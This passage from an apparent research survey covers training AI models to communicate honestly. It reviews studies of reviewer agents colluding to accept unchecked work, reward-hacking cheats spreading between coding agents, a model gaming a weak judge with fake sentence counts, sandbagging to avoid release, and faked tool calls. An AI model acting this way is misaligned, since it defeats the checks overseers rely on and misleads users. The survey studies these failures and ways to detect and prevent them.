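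The trained agents rejected more often, so they faced more discouraging feedback than before. They still wrote some notes relaxing the rule, but they accepted work without checking it in the next episode after only 9% of these notes, compared with 72% before training. Training therefore made the agents less likely to follow such notes, and it also made the notes rarer.

The improvement also doesn't depend on training both agents. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and its partner did so in 69.0%. When both agents were untrained, they did so in 72.5%. One trained reviewer can therefore resist a peer that approves almost everything, though it doesn't change the peer's behaviour.

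In the impossible version of the game, a reviewer that always rejects gives no more information about the work than one that always accepts, so the version in which agents can send their logs is a better test of usefulness. In that version, the trained model accepted the work in 92.3% of cases where the complete log arrived, about the same as before training, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. But its acceptances of work without a complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. About a third of those remaining acceptances did follow a complete log, but the checking program didn't recognise it because its text format was slightly different.

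That program is also the method's main limitation. It splits the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the peer's messages. A similar check could confirm that code passed its tests before anyone approved it, but not that a reviewer had good grounds for approving an essay. The agents must also be unable to alter the record. Luo and colleagues mention an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and suggest signed tool outputs as a safeguard.

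All of these results come from one kind of game. The training still worked when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but they didn't test whether it carries over to a different rule.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reading each other's work can also teach agents to cheat, even if they never review it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had passed the automatic tests.

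Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated even with nothing to copy. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Many agents still cheated when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been caught. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an acceptance acts as permission and the code provides a working method, so a rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work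 better than labelling them, but Vaid didn't test this.

Warnings worked best early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the tests had accepted it.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that another Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The spread also varied with the task. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% within four rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055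 agents cheated on another.

Vaid didn't train any models, so the experiments don't show whether the habit would last after training. They do suggest a risk for any training game in which players can read earlier rounds, because one wrongly rewarded cheat could appear in many later training examples.

A separate reviewer reduces this risk but can also be swayed by official approval. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

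### Which designs invite collusion

Shi, Zhang and Yang reduced collusion by limiting how much history the agents could see, and Cahyono ended it by wiping the agents' memory. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for each verdict, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion. But agents need their memory for long tasks, and PROVE shows that training can suppress collusion without removing their memory.

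Sharing weights between a model and its checker is a known risk when the checker's approval is also the model's reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to follow instructions and to check whether it had followed them. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, consistent with a drift towards approving everything. When different, frozen models did the checking, the score rose to as much as 85.0%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. With a frozen copy of the original model as the checker, the score was almost unchanged at 73.8%. The copy was too weak a checker to raise the score, but the score didn't collapse, which suggests that updating the model and its checker together caused the earlier drop.

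Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared version by also training it on labelled examples of good and bad work and by penalising doubtful approvals. It then reached 77.0%. *V1* (2026) warns of another shortcut, in which a model that plays both roles writes empty solutions because they are easy to judge correctly.

The effect of shared rewards is mostly inferred. A shared reward removes any reason to expose a partner, but splitting it wouldn't solve the problem in the peer-checking game, where blind acceptance would earn just as many points if each agent were scored only on its own verdicts. Luo and colleagues kept the shared reward throughout, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it contributes.

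Strictly opposed rewards should prevent collusion, because if the players' total reward is fixed, no joint behaviour can increase both their rewards. The debate experiments fit this prediction, since the critics attacked even correct solutions when one model played both sides. However, those experiments weren't tests of collusion. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes how a designer must balance deterring bad work against preserving the reviewer's incentive to look for it.

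Mixing different models offers limited protection against collusion. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a fresh agent from another company while rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 games. With two fresh agents from different companies, it formed in 38 of 90. In pricing games, where sellers collude by keeping prices high, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion. Only markets with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average market with only one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that using models of different sizes didn't prevent collusion either.

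Using different models may still catch more unintentional mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges approve wrong answers they would have given themselves, and are especially generous to weaker models from their own family. The developer ends up with wrong work approved, as with collusion, even though the judges aren't colluding. Variety has limited benefit here too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

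Evidence rules have the strongest experimental support of these safeguards, though only where a program can check the evidence. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, an auditor that suspects a bug in code writes a test that the code should fail if the bug is real, and a program runs it. The auditor must therefore back any objection with a failing test, but if it raises no objection, nobody can tell whether it looked for bugs.

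## Testing whether honesty lasts outside the game

The developer can install a check on evidence in the game, but after training the policy talks to people about questions that no program will check. The developer therefore has to find out whether it still communicates honestly. A high reward in the game doesn't show this, because a policy can also earn one by learning to exploit its judge or listener.

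### Choosing the comparisons

If the trained policy beats the untrained model, the game may be the reason, but so may extra practice on similar questions. Comparisons with other models can distinguish these explanations:

| Compare the game with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The untrained model, with a prompt that asks for caution | Whether an instruction would have been enough |
| Training on correctness alone | Whether the listener adds anything, if the game uses an answer key |
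| The judge-only baseline | Whether the opponent adds anything |
| Training on a ground-truth reward | How much accuracy the game loses, if it does without an answer key |

All the training runs need the same questions, similar amounts of computation and equal effort on prompts, since designers tend to spend longer on their own method. Accuracy can fall late in training, as it did with the judge-only baseline in the debate experiments, so a fair comparison includes both the final version of each model and the best one.

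The tests should then move away from the training conditions one step at a time: new questions on the same subject, other subjects, a listener from another model family, and finally people. If performance drops at one of these steps, the developer has a good idea of what the policy had adapted to. Tests of persuasion should also repeat the original question outside the conversation, in case the model only said it agreed.

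### When fewer errors mean fewer answers

In this invented example, two games produce the same fall in the number of wrong answers that a listener accepts:

| Out of 100 questions | Untrained | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 60 | 30 | 59 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 27 | 52 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 15 | 15 |
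| Share of wrong answers accepted | 75% | 75% | 42% |
| Precision | 64% | 64% | 78% |

Model A has merely stopped answering half the questions, whether or not it knew the answers. The listener still accepts three quarters of its wrong answers, and users no longer get half of the right ones. Model B answers almost as often as before, but its wrong answers are easier to recognise.

Precision reveals the problem here only because model A abstains at random. If it skipped the hardest questions instead, its precision would rise even if its tone still carried no information. Choosing which questions to skip takes skill, but the untrained model may already have that skill, as Yue and Vance's did. A developer can test this by letting the untrained model abstain as often as the trained one and comparing the two models' remaining answers.

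Current models show the same trade-off. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Whether users are better off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

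### Rewarding one model for its stated confidence

A game also has to do better than methods that train one model with no other players. The simplest of these asks the model for an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right, then scores both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

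Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. It earns 0.49 on average by saying 70%, and 0.40 by claiming certainty. In general, a model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right does best by stating $q=p$, which earns

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence earns nothing, but under the simple matching payoff for a speaker and listener, nonsense in a doubtful tone earns nearly the full score.

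Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If the second term were the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, a model with 30% confidence in its best answer would average −0.31 by giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly, but it could score 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a rule with a suitable limit on its penalties avoids this problem.

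They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of those paragraphs were missing, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
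|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ground-truth reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ground-truth reward, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the model trained on correctness alone was worse calibrated than before training, and its stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That model is a fairly weak baseline because it wasn't trained to state its confidence. RLCR's ECE was only slightly better than that of the second model, a stronger baseline, but RLCR doesn't require running two models.

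RLCR's calibration still got much worse on new subjects, where its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA would have expected an error of three points. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Training can also reward a model for reporting honestly on its answer, separately from the reward for the answer itself. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first completes a task. When prompted again, it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore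 keeps the reward for cheating and gets additional reward for admitting it.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage is of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so it makes confessions look more reliable than they are. A model that misbehaves in 8% of cases and fails to confess in half of those would score only 4%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that the model admitted its misbehaviour at least half the time on 11 of the 12 tests.

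In the most interesting experiment, the same weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The judge became worse at detecting these failures as training went on, but by the end the model confessed to nearly all of them.

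*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has a higher expected reward. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying as long as the judge recognises a true confession more than half the time. The judge should find this easy, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

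The argument depends on the judge being able to tell a confession from a denial. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that checking a model's claim that its work is fine can be as hard as checking the work. The commenter expects confessions to expose blatant cheating by early advanced systems, but to help much less with superhuman ones that can predict which lies will go undetected.

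It's also uncertain whether the training made the model more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The main change was that the model more often admitted it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it wasn't sure whether it had misbehaved. The model could have changed in this way just by checking its behaviour more carefully. A better test would use situations in which the untrained model lies in its confession.

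Results also appeared to get worse on one test where a model had a reason to fail on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the confession or the original reasoning, and in many cases the confession was less useful. They note that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but leave out problems the developers didn't think of.

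A model can also confess too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions might be accurate, since models can invent citations without special training. But a test that counts only missed confessions would reward a model for admitting to everything.

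Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could affect ordinary performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off while the main model works.

### What another player adds

RLCR is the better starting point when there is an answer key and users can work with percentages. It needs no listener or opponent, so the model has no partner to exploit or collude with, and there is no co-training to stabilise. Confession training needs a judge but no labels, and it can run alongside almost any other training.

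A listener becomes useful when the wording matters. RLCR scores the confidence stated at the end, so a model could invent a backstory, sound sure of itself, and then state 40%, which would still mislead someone who reads only the prose. LACIE rewards the impression the whole response makes, although its listener can't detect an invented detail. Neither set of experiments includes the other method, so we don't know whether training on a stated percentage would also improve the tone.

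An opponent can point out errors when there is no answer key, which RLCR can't do, and errors the model itself hasn't noticed, which a confession can't reveal. Models also seem to need practice with disagreement to learn when to change an answer, and neither single-model method provides it. These benefits justify adding an opponent only if they appear in a direct comparison, so RLCR should be one of the baselines for any game that uses an answer key.

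### Comparing statements with beliefs

Accuracy and calibration don't measure whether a model says what it believes. Developers can use the MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues to test this before and after training. It compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts.

One fact in the benchmark is that the San Diego Zoo has no living woolly mammoths. The test asks the model about this directly three times, then asks two related questions. If all five answers fit together, they count as the model's belief. A different prompt gives the model a reason to say the opposite, such as a job writing publicity. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and a program records one of three results:

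- **Honest:** the statement matches the belief.
- **Lie:** the statement contradicts the belief.
- **Evasion or no belief:** the model avoids the claim under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent.

The automatic results agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies matched the test's result 83.6% of the time.

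In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard now score about 96%, which means they lie in about 4% of cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The original finding that larger models lie more may no longer hold. *Smarter models lie less* reports the opposite trend on the leaderboard, but describes the correlation as not very strong.

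Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

The leaderboard's scores have the same problem as the count of false acceptances. The score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and inconsistent beliefs raise it. Scale Labs puts these at about 25–35% of responses. If that holds for the leading models, a model that scores 96% explicitly told the truth in only 61–71% of cases. A model that learned from a game to evade every awkward question would get a perfect score.

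A commenter suggested leaving out evasions, which are neither clearly honest nor dishonest. A member of Ren's team replied that this could make comparisons unfair, because each model would then be scored on a different set of questions. A developer comparing two versions of one model can avoid the dispute by reporting the shares of honest, dishonest and evasive answers.

MASK can also miss a falsehood that training has made consistent. If a game teaches a model to say that the zoo has mammoths, and the model also says so in reply to neutral questions, MASK counts the statement as honest because it matches the model's apparent belief. The developer should compare the neutral answers with those from before training. If the model used to answer correctly and no longer does, the game may have taught it to lie in both settings or damaged its knowledge.

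### Debating for and against a belief

The distinction between belief and truth also matters for debate, which relies on lies being harder to defend. Most experiments assign one debater a wrong answer, but a debater that believes the wrong answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured beliefs first. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, five times each, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

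All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and when arguing alone. This supports the idea that sincerity has an advantage.

Other results were less encouraging. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to offer more evidence. Training on such ratings could therefore reward insincere arguments, even if training on debate verdicts rewarded sincere ones. When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's belief and let the model choose a side, it often chose the judge's. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a large advantage in nearly every pairing.

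The judge's own opinions may explain much of the main result. Haiku picked the same side of a question in 78–86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the debaters and the judge mostly agree, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's, and will win more often without arguing any better. Carro and colleagues also didn't train the debaters, so their study can't show whether the advantage would last after thousands of training attempts to win from either side.

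### People as the final listeners

The final test is with people, because a deployed model will inform or mislead them. But a model can easily win people's acceptance without being honest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The models changed people's opinions more than any group of humans did, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The models led these debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

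The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Under those limits, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

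People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

A game that rewarded human acceptance could therefore teach a model to make more claims, and the model would then do well on a test that measured only acceptance. These results are about political opinions, and people may judge a short factual answer more carefully. The link between claims and persuasion is also partly correlational, because the limits on the models changed their speed and length as well as the number of claims. But the finding fits the experiments in which approval rose and correctness did not.

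A better human test uses questions with known answers and counts how many right and wrong answers people accept. Responses from the trained and untrained models should be of similar length, so that neither gains an advantage from length. Some participants should also have the time and sources to check the answers. If the trained model's advantage disappears for them, the advantage probably came from how it presented its answers.

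The test also has to be large enough. Suppose people accept 40% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 30% of the trained model's. A study needs about 350 independent judgements of wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The LACIE study had about 40, which was enough only because the effect was much larger. The prover-verifier games study of human checkers was far larger, but people had little time to check each solution.

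Immediate reactions can also differ from lasting ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Researchers testing a model's honesty could also follow up with people to ask which of its false claims they still believe.
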